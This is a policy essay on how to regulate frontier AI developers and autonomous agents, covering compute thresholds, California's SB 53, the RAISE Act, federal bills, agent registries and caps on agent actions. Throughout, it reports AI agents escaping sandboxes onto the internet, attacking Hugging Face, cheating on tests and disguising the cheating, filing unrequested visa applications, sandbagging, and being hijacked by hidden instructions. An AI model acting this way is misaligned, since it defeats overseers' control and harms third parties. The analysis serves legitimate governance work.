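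Results on autonomy depend just as much on the scoring rules. Suppose a law covered models with a time horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below that threshold if METR counted its cheating as failure and far above it if METR counted cheating as success, so whether the law covered the model would depend on a choice its drafters might never have considered. For a law about loss of control, successful cheating should probably count as success, since such a law is meant to cover models that get around the rules to reach their goals. A 40-hour threshold would also be well above the longest time horizon that METR thinks it can measure reliably.

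Tests are better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't. Erben and colleagues note that scores depend on how testers phrase their requests, and that a model may fail because nobody found the right way to ask. A developer can also deliberately make its model underperform, or release a different version from the one it submitted. Models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from ordinary use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave once released.

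A capability test also needs a model that is at least partly trained. OpenAI's agents were already reaching the internet without permission during training in May, so a test just before release would have come too late. Because regulators can know a model's expected compute before training starts, a crude compute threshold is still useful alongside a more accurate test.

Members of the US Congress are nonetheless moving towards tests with legal force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills under which a new regulator would arrange for advanced models to be evaluated and the government could block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before each release. If any of these bills passes, a disagreement about how many attempts a test should allow could decide whether a product goes on sale.

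### Ability without access

The landlord's agent needed very little ability to flood the bakery. A much weaker model with the same access to the maintenance calendar could have done the same damage, while a far more capable model that could only answer the landlord's questions would have needed his help. As Feng and colleagues argued, how freely an agent works is a design decision. A capability score doesn't measure what the model is connected to, whether it has to ask before acting, or how inclined it is to misuse its ability.

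Capability thresholds are a poor way to address everyday harm. A small, cheap model can write false threats to a furniture shop's debtors. No sensible threshold would cover such a model, so debtors would still need rules on debt collection to protect them.

The objection is weaker for catastrophic harm. Access is easy to grant, since a user can connect a model to a bank account in minutes. A model that is good enough at hacking can also obtain access nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. For the most capable models, ability and access aren't really separate, so a regulator has good reason to look at ability first.

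Even so, dangerous ability is a better reason to examine a model and require safeguards than to ban it outright. Hugging Face's staff needed a model that understood hacking to investigate the attack on their company, and a law that kept every such model off the market would have left them worse off. Cohen's case for a ban is different because he claims that no test could show the agents he describes to be safe. That isn't yet true of models whose main danger is their skill at hacking.

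### Filters, updates and combined triggers

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is not a sufficient measure on its own. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as most useful for initially identifying which models need closer evaluation, and Ansari reaches much the same view. A threshold used as this kind of filter should be low, since examining a harmless model does less harm than missing a dangerous one. But under the AI Act, a model that exceeds the threshold is immediately subject to legal duties unless its provider successfully objects. The EU's threshold is therefore more than a filter, and setting it too low has greater drawbacks.

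Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because the current one would include too many models, some of them from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would require raising it often. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about 30 public models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025 and only two had exceeded 10²⁶. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶.

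More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold instead. If legislators want to cover every model that can do a particular dangerous thing, they should lower the threshold as developers need less compute to produce that ability. The same threshold can't also give them early notice of the newest and least understood models, because for that they should raise it as training runs grow.

The AI Act's capability test leans towards the first aim. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) quotes the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2029, when it may be far behind the most advanced models. Society may have better defences by then, but the definition doesn't take them into account.

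Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. The Commission can change it, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that it hadn't committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged an update. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the department's role as offering guidance to the legislature, which would still have to act on it.

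American export controls show what can happen when a technical definition falls behind. In the 1990s the government defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years. Raising the limit on time wouldn't have fixed an obsolete measure, just as raising a training threshold wouldn't make it account for the reasoning a model does at run time.

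Combining triggers can help, but the effect depends on whether the law joins them with "or" or "and". California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used each in turn. The May draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, which would have brought in efficient small models. The final bill replaced the performance test with a cost requirement, so a model had to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. As computing got cheaper, some very large models would have fallen below the cost threshold and outside the law. SB 53 also narrows its scope with an "and", since most of its obligations apply only to frontier developers whose revenue exceeds its threshold.

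None of these combinations accounts for access. A legislature could base rules for agents on both a capability score and what someone lets the model do, as in the earlier example of a hospital that must do a security review before connecting patient records to a model with strong hacking skills. It could let anyone use such a model to study captured malware on an isolated computer, but require constant monitoring once the model could reach outside networks. The duty would then fall on whoever connects the model, including companies that have never trained one. It would not have covered OpenAI's agents when they first got onto the internet, because nobody had connected them. Preventing that kind of escape requires a duty that applies to the developer before anyone grants access.

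## Should the rules fall on the companies that build AI?

In May 2026, only OpenAI could keep its test agents off the internet, so a duty on developers would have fallen on the right company. But a legislature still has to decide which developers to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. In July 2025, they thought that five to ten American firms were working at the frontier.

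Under this kind of entity-based regulation, a covered company would have duties concerning all its risky activities, including how it trains and tests models, who can use them before release and how it guards its secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict those duties should be. A mild law might only require companies to disclose their tests and precautions, while a severe one might subject them to constant inspections, like those at nuclear power plants. A law between these extremes might require a company to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board.

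### Medicines, banks and models

American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, which works because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks. A safe agent may become unsafe within a day because somebody has found out how to hijack it with instructions hidden on a web page.

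Some of the dangers they describe come from people rather than from any model. A spy could steal a training method, a saboteur could get a job on the security team, or the directors could quietly abolish the committee that reviews dangerous experiments. Models can also be more dangerous in combination. Suppose a developer has one model that works skilfully on its own but is weak in biology, and a much less capable model trained on secret data about pathogens. Each might pass its safety test, even though the first could make good use of information the second could supply.

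Rules triggered by dangerous capabilities have a further drawback. If a developer comes under the law by discovering that its model deceives people, it has a reason not to look. A legislature can remove that incentive by making every large developer look, but then the size of the company is the trigger. (Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject compute thresholds, for much the same reasons as other critics.)

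A law that requires a report on each new model also has to define "new", which is difficult when developers constantly retrain their models, combine them and connect them to other software. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies instead report at regular intervals, and before any major decision likely to greatly increase capabilities or create a serious new risk.

Their own approach needs definitions too. The sample statute has to specify which research counts towards the $1 billion, and the definition depends partly on whether developers expect the resulting models to reason about as well as people. Lawyers could argue over that for years. But spending is far easier to measure than reasoning, and a company that spends several billion dollars a year on AI would have little basis for claiming that it falls below the threshold.

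### Risks that users can't see

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to use-based regulation of the most advanced systems for a different reason. If a model learns to deceive people, it probably does so in training, and users will seldom be able to tell. The user may also be the victim, and a law that requires people to use AI responsibly does nothing for someone whose AI system is blackmailing them.

They also argue that rules on use apply to so many people that they can be more burdensome than rules on developers. Texas's HB 1709 defined a "decision" so broadly that it might have covered choosing who sees a job advertisement. A company that posted a vacancy on social media might then have had to write an impact assessment, because the network's algorithm chooses who sees the post. This is a good argument against HB 1709 but a weaker one against use-based regulation in general. California's SB 947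 avoids the problem by covering only discipline and dismissal.

The two critics would keep rules on use. They accept that an insurer might reasonably have to assess software that decides claims, and they leave ordinary crimes such as identity fraud to existing law. Their proposal addresses the new risks posed by the most advanced systems.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Suppose 1,000 companies use an agent to pay their suppliers, and the underlying model sometimes follows instructions hidden in an invoice. Each company has a 2% chance of losing $1 million to a fraudster who exploits this. A company can spend $5,000 on extra checks, which reduce its chance to 1.8%. The developer can spend $200,000 retraining the model, which reduces the chance to 0.5% for every company. These figures are invented.

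| Who takes the precaution | Cost | Expected loss prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | $5,000 | 0.2% × $1 million = $2,000 | Loses $3,000 |
| All 1,000 users | $5 million | $2 million | Loses $3 million |
| The developer | $200,000 | 1.5% × $1 million × 1,000 = $15 million | Gains $14.8 million |

Making the users liable wouldn't persuade them to run the checks, because a sensible company won't pay $5,000 to save $2,000. The users could each pay the developer $200 to retrain the model, but they may not know about the weakness, and each would rather let the others pay. A duty on the developer avoids both problems.

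The result depends on the figures. The retraining would cost more than it saved if there were 13 users or fewer, or if the retrained model rejected so many genuine invoices that each company lost more than $14,800 in value. Users may also have a better precaution than any available to the developer. If each company could limit its agent's unapproved payments to $10,000 in total, at no cost, its expected loss would fall from $20,000 to $200.

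The example fails for the landlord's flooded bakery. The developer could have spent millions on the model without learning that a maintenance calendar controlled the boiler. The landlord could have prevented the flood just by keeping the agent out of the calendar.

The example supports duties on developers in general, but not specifically Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold of $1 billion a year, since a developer with 1,000 business customers may spend far less. The case for singling out the largest companies rests on the dangers of the most advanced systems, including those no customer has used.

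### Agents that work for their own developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that secretly uses an unreleased model to make money on financial markets. A rule on use could cover this, because trading is a regulated activity whoever does it. Such a rule is harder to think of when a developer uses an unreliable model to train its next model or guard its own network. Few sector regulators have jurisdiction over those jobs, and the model's mistakes could spread to everything the company builds afterwards.

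The Hugging Face break-in is the best-known harm from a developer's internal use of agents, but not the only one. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said that an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. No customer had asked the model to do this. An immigration lawyer who used AI to file false applications would break existing rules, but those rules offer little guidance on how an AI company should isolate its experiments.

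An entity-based law can directly regulate how a developer uses AI internally. It can require the developer to record what its agents do, restrict which networks they can reach, and tell the authorities if any escape. But the American laws now in force are fairly modest.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", or companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law therefore combines a trigger based on the model with one based on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such hybrids a sensible intermediate step.

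A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

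- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- evade the control of its developer or user;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

The last category is unusual because it requires developers to consider in advance serious acts that no person chose. But the definition only determines which risks a developer must assess. It doesn't make the model a criminal or the developer liable for the theft.

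The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use, by default every three months. This gives officials some knowledge of systems that have no outside users.

The duty to report incidents is weaker. A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents tried to make their cheating look legitimate,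 so a regulator might have a case, but OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably reply that fooling a marking system isn't the sort of deception legislators had in mind.

The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million per violation, or less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, observes in *Congress Should Do Something* that a company can comply by publishing a document that meets the formal requirements but reveals little. His example is xAI, whose framework he calls barebones. He still thinks a light touch suits a state law.

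### New York's second draft

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law much closer to California's.

The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, large developers must also keep their ownership and business details on file with the state. New York has put its Department of Financial Services in charge of supervision, which fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison with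 banks. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as a federal department could.

In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a similar measure, SB 315, which adds independent audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. So far that consensus covers only documentation, since none of these three laws requires a developer to get approval before it trains, uses or releases a model.

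### Use for the states, development for Congress

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Eleven months later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, Congress would adopt duties much like California's and add independent audits every six months. In return, it would prohibit states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, which lawyers call pre-emption.

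The draft would have let states keep their general laws and their power over what happens after a model is deployed, including its sale and use. It would have taken away their power over development, the stage at which OpenAI's agents first got out. That would have left states with rules on use, the kind that autonomy weakens most. This division might be reasonable if the federal rules were strong, because federal officials have more expertise and developers would have to meet one national rule instead of several different ones.

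But development and use are hard to separate. New York prohibits certain features in chatbots for children, and if a company has to retrain its model to remove one, it could argue that the state is regulating development. Internal use is even harder to classify. The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, so a state rule on agents that a laboratory uses privately for months might count as regulating either development or use. Bullock expected courts to read the ban more broadly than its supporters did, and he judged the draft harmful on balance for that reason, although he considered its federal rules the best yet proposed.

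According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft federal rules defined a critical safety incident without requiring actual injury or damage, which would have made it easier to cover something like the Hugging Face attack. But unlike the state laws, the draft didn't count a model's attempt to deceive its developer as one. It also required developers to set up confidential channels for reporting catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued.

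### From the FRONTIER Act to three rival bills

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the advanced-AI part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. That was two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the sponsors had been revising the text for seven weeks. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the revision narrowed the pre-emption of state laws. The Act would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports.

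The office's release is a collection of praise for the bill, so it isn't neutral, but several supporters had reservations. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Anton Leicht, who favours policies aimed at the inputs to AI, valued the bill for the insight it would give into "labs-as-entities and their internal deployments".

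Congress moved more slowly after that. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act again and two rival bills had appeared. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three would override stronger state laws. Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking.

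The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both it and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before each release, would rely on private organisations to do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline that House members Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published in November. They followed it with a discussion draft.

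The SAFE AI Act draft does the most to address autonomy. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally and again before release. Officials could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let the government ban fully automated AI research. A test before internal use can't catch misbehaviour during training, but evaluators working on site might notice it.

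The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could then seek the cost of rebuilding its machines from OpenAI without finding a person who ordered the attack. In the invoice example, a developer that had to pay its customers' victims would have a reason to spend $200,000 on retraining. Large developers can also pay most claims, unlike the two-person company with little to lose. None of this would help soon, since most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. Only the power to issue emergency halt orders would apply almost at once.

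### The White House acts without Congress

The Trump administration began with an order, signed by the president in June 2026, that asked developers to let national security agencies examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The review was voluntary, and the order gave the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

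On 12 June the administration also applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable model. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic had to withdraw it from the public. After that, refusing a voluntary review looked risky. The Center for American Progress, a think tank generally critical of Trump, calls the result "de facto licensing" without explicit authority from Congress. Bullock, who advocates federal AI regulation, uses almost the same words.

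The administration finished the detailed rules for these reviews in August but didn't publish them. Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Under one reported rule, the model would stay in a high-security environment during the review. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) infers that the developer's staff might have only limited access to it. If so, the framework would restrict internal use more than SB 53 does.

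*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 30 September) reported that six companies had signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, promising independent audits and internal controls. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the commitment as a route to self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions open. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force also told laboratories to report incidents and rogue behaviour after the visa applications came to light.

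The commitment had no deadlines until 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if no audit took place for months.

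Only some of these measures are law:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main demands on developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force | Publish and follow a safety framework; assess internal use; report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Law, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Proposed | Undergo outside evaluation; the government could block dangerous models |
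| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Get approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Let officials test models before internal or outside use; pay for models' unintended actions |
| June order and review framework | Executive policy, officially voluntary | Submit the most capable models for review before release |
| Joint Commitment | Voluntary pledge by six companies | Hire an auditor; adopt internal controls |

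### Open weights and foreign laboratories

Entity-based regulation can't recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. But it can require a large company to consider what strangers might do with the weights before it publishes them, which may lead the company not to publish.

Fortune reports that some open-weight developers are worried because they don't know whether the government would accept their models for review. If it won't, customers may prefer closed models that appear to have official approval. A public law with clear criteria would be fairer to these companies than a framework they can't read.

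Congress can require foreign companies to follow American rules to do business in the United States, but a laboratory that only publishes model weights online may have no American business to lose. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if very dangerous capabilities become widespread, rules on the largest companies may not be enough. Restrictions on who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt these would work without intensive cooperation between governments. They say they have no very good answer beyond investing heavily in defences.

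The objection shows that entity-based regulation is incomplete, but it is a weak reason to exempt American companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a company in San Francisco, which an American law would easily have covered.

### Companies below the line

A revenue threshold can miss a company that has enormous funding but sells nothing. The forum post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. The Great American AI Act draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so a laboratory with billions from investors but no customers would have had no duties under its frontier rules. This gap is especially bad for internal deployment, because a company without customers uses all its models internally.

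Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger mostly avoids this problem because it is based on spending. A company might try to split its research among several subsidiaries, each spending just under $1 billion, but American courts and regulators have long treated related companies as one. This would also be hard to hide because there are so few companies at the frontier.

A small company that builds something dangerous cheaply would still fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover more such companies, but it would also burden harmless startups and give the few expert regulators more companies to oversee. A legislature could instead add a separate rule for models that pose specific dangers, such as those trained on data about pathogens.

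### Regulators and the companies they regulate

When rules apply to half a dozen very rich companies, each company has a strong interest in who writes them. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model that posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026).

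These figures match those in California's SB 53, which uses them to determine which risks a company must study. Under Anthropic's draft, however, officials would have to establish a risk of catastrophe before they could stop a release. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

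A threshold based on size is easy to understand, which also makes it easy to lobby against, as happened in banking. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold for its strictest bank rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had argued for a higher threshold, had roughly $200 billion when it collapsed in 2023.

Auditors can have divided loyalties too. Under the Illinois measure, the AI company chooses and pays its auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Federal licences and rules on conflicts of interest would help. He also noticed that the Great American AI Act draft was unclear about what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate.

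The government could do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for regulation, suggests that this might be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading laboratories. It also warns that any requirement to test before release is only as effective as the agency that runs the tests. If the evaluators can't keep up, officials must either delay every model or approve models they haven't properly examined.

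### Would it slow innovation?

The paperwork alone shouldn't slow the largest developers much. A compliance department that cost $2 million a year would add 0.2% to the budget of a company that spends $1 billion on research. Delaying releases for review would do more harm. At the faster growth rate METR measured, models' time horizons increase by about 17% in 30 days, so a month's review makes customers wait for a noticeably better product. Some of those customers would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

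Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on use can do more economic damage than rules on developers. They cite Jeffrey Ding's argument that countries gain from a general-purpose technology mainly by using it widely, which rules on use discourage. A law that covers ten developers leaves millions of businesses free to experiment. This is a fair defense of disclosure rules and audits, but a less convincing one of the SAFE AI Act draft, which would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. The draft's supporters would have to argue that some innovation is dangerous enough to slow deliberately.

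### What customers change afterwards

A developer may do everything right and never learn that a customer has added a harmful setting, like the one that led the furniture shop's agent to repeat its threats.

When a customer has changed an AI system, the developer's liability for unintended actions could be too broad or too narrow. If the developer always has to pay, it covers every customer's mistakes and may refuse to sell to small firms. If any change by a customer releases the developer from liability, a careless developer will point to the changes, which nearly every business customer makes. A court could divide the damages according to who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, but it would need records from all the companies involved.

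Developers can reduce these risks by publishing known weaknesses, setting safe defaults and testing their models with common tools, but they can't check what each building's maintenance calendar controls.

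## What could rules for agents themselves add?

Most of the harmful things an agent could do require other people's systems. A bank makes its payments, an email service delivers its messages, and a wholesaler accepts or refuses its orders. These companies could check whose agent is making a request and what it has permission to do, even though they can't see what the user typed or how the underlying model scored on a hacking test. Several proposals would make legal duties apply when a running agent acts through these systems.

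### One payment, step by step

Suppose a garden centre uses an agent to restock its shelves. A software company hosts the agent, and the manager has told it to keep the shop supplied through the spring. In March it orders 600 ceramic pots for $8,400. A system that combined the main proposals might handle the order like this:

| Step | What happens | What goes on record | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
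| Registration | A registry checks the garden centre and the software company, then issues the agent an identity code and credentials | Who is legally responsible, their address, and what the agent may do | The registry, by refusing |
| Order | The agent presents its credentials, and the wholesaler checks them with the registry | The order and the agent's code, in both companies' logs | The wholesaler |
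| Approval | The payment is over $5,000, so the agent has to ask the manager | What the manager saw and how she answered | The manager |
| Payment | The bank checks the code and the approval, then pays | The amount, payee and time | The bank, or the software company by pausing the agent |
| Complaint | Another supplier reports unpaid orders, and an investigator uses the code to find the garden centre | The complaint and the registry's decision | The registry, by suspending the code |

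Much of the proposed record-keeping comes from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). An identifier can be as simple as a line of text added to each request the agent sends to another company's software. It may show only that an agent is involved, or it may identify the particular agent, which is far more useful after a complaint. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an "agent card" with details such as the agent's goal, tools and any earlier incidents. A bank could then turn away agents that don't meet its security standards.

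The garden centre is liable for the order only if the law makes it liable. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, separates this question from registration. A legislature decides who is liable, and the wholesaler uses the register to look up where to send the legal papers. She calls it "glib" to reply that the user is responsible, because the wholesaler may be unable to find out who the user is.

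Hadfield also sees a reasonable chance that the law will eventually let agents own property and be sued in their own names, as companies can. The garden centre could then avoid liability by leaving claimants to sue an agent that owned only $300. She accepts that such agents would need assets or insurance.

### What the records are good for

Software can automatically log everything it does, which Kolt considers an advantage over human agents. But a log of actions doesn't explain them. For example, it might show that the garden centre's agent passed over two cheaper wholesalers but contain no reliable reason for that choice.

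Logs also differ from live monitoring, in which software checks each action as it happens and may keep no record. Chan and colleagues think live monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools. The software company could pause a suspicious payment until the manager confirmed it, much as banks do with cards. Live monitoring is little help with a hiring agent that slightly favours one group in each of 500 decisions. To find that pattern, somebody has to keep the logs, possibly for years after the agent stops running.

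In 2024, AI companies were already selling business customers services that promised not to log their activity, and Google's version kept records for only 72 hours. Outsiders traced the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents months after it happened. A company that had deleted its records after three days might have been unable to confirm or deny its involvement.

A personal agent's log could include more sensitive information than the garden centre's, such as its user's medical appointments, debts and messages to her sister. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or hosting companies could use such records for surveillance, since agents' activity passes through a few companies and may be easier to watch than people's. The researchers suggest collecting less about low-risk agents, and releasing logs that identify a user only when there is a compelling reason, perhaps with an independent adjudicator's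 approval. Because they want more research on these drawbacks, they don't call for immediate adoption.

### Registration as an off-switch

Employers in many countries face penalties if they don't check that a new employee is allowed to work there. Hadfield would put a similar duty on businesses that deal with agents. If the registry revoked an agent's code, the wholesaler and the bank would have to refuse it, and the agent would quickly lose its economic value. This is a clever way to enforce a rule because the registry doesn't have to find the agent or gain access to the company that runs it. It could work on a foreign agent too, so long as the agent was trying to do business with local companies.

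Requiring agents to have identifiers works less well when an agent poses as a person. Banks have a reasonable chance of catching such an agent because they already have to identify their customers. A website that anyone can visit anonymously doesn't, because most of its human visitors have no identifier either. To catch these agents, the site would have to make everyone prove that they were human, which would considerably reduce visitors' privacy.

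Registration would therefore have done little to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could have attached an identifier to all the traffic its agents were supposed to send, but the agents got onto the internet by routes OpenAI hadn't opened. Registered agents can also go wrong. Zhao notes in *China's new AI rules* that research on open-source agents has found stolen credentials and hidden instructions that hijack an agent. In either case, the wholesaler would still see a valid code.

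People can also run an agent on their own hardware, with no hosting company to attach a code or keep a log. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could look for large groups of such agents. Someone running one agent on a laptop would escape notice, though they would still need a registered agent to deal with any business that checked registration.

It is hard to decide who should run the registry. Hadfield notes that private registries can govern only the parties to a deal and their own members. A cyclist hit by a car can have the car's number plate traced without joining a club, and someone harmed by an agent shouldn't have to join one either. Private registries that charge the companies they register might also compete for business by asking fewer questions. But a government registry could let officials see what everyone's agents do and shut down agents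 that belong to their critics.

Even an honest registry could do a lot of damage by mistake. If 10,000 shops used the software company's agents and the registry revoked all the agents' codes, none of those shops could restock the next morning. The law would need to provide a quick appeal and, except in emergencies, probably a hearing before any codes were revoked. If the wholesaler had to check the register at every order, an outage would stop every agent, including those that had followed the rules.

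### Agents that create agents

The garden centre's agent might split its work among 40 copies of itself, each dealing with one supplier. If each copy could spend $5,000 without approval, together they could spend $200,000. A sensible rule would make the copies share the original's code and limits, so that all 40 together could spend only $5,000.

The software company can enforce this for copies it knows about on its own computers. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had created another. It is harder still when an agent recruits one from a different company, because each company's log then records only part of what happened. An agent card could help by recording whether a person or another agent had started the agent, but only if whoever filled it in was truthful.

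### Limits on how long an agent may act alone

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes limiting the number of actions an agent may take before a human steps in. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, is mainly worried about human extinction. He argues that regulators can't observe the whole state of the world to work out when an agent is about to cause a catastrophe, but that an agent's actions are easy to record. A sequence of thousands of actions might cause harm even if each one is harmless by itself.

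In its simplest form, his rule expands an agent's freedom one step at a time. If there is good evidence that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries a very low risk, the agent may take up to T actions in a row. The developer or deployer would give a regulator a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Once it reached the limit, the agent would have to stop unless it continued under careful supervision.

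Nobody could test every sequence of actions, though. An agent with 20 possible actions can take ten in a row in 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, ways, and each further step multiplies this by 20. In practice, the evidence would be a record of agents causing no trouble so far. Such a record would be useful, but less so if an agent might be waiting for a chance to cause harm.

The limit also depends on what counts as one action. A cap of 50 emails would have stopped the furniture shop's agent after 50 false threats instead of 1,400. But if the agent could send a single message to 1,400 addresses, the same cap might not have stopped it. The landlord's agent needed only one calendar entry to flood the bakery. Osogami accepts that a sequence's length doesn't measure risk directly, but argues that longer sequences give an agent more ways to do harm.

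The Hugging Face attack shows why someone has to count agents' actions together. If the 700 agents that joined in took all of its roughly 17,600 actions, each took about 25 on average. Few agents would have reached a cap of 100 actions each, but the group would have reached a shared cap of 100 after about 20 minutes.

Osogami proposes counting cooperating agents as a group, using a graph that links their actions. But he relies on a central controller to keep count, or on the agents to tell one another what they have done. OpenAI's agents were talking through a channel the company hadn't enabled, so a central controller would have missed the connection. Osogami admits he has no solution for agents that work together by accident.

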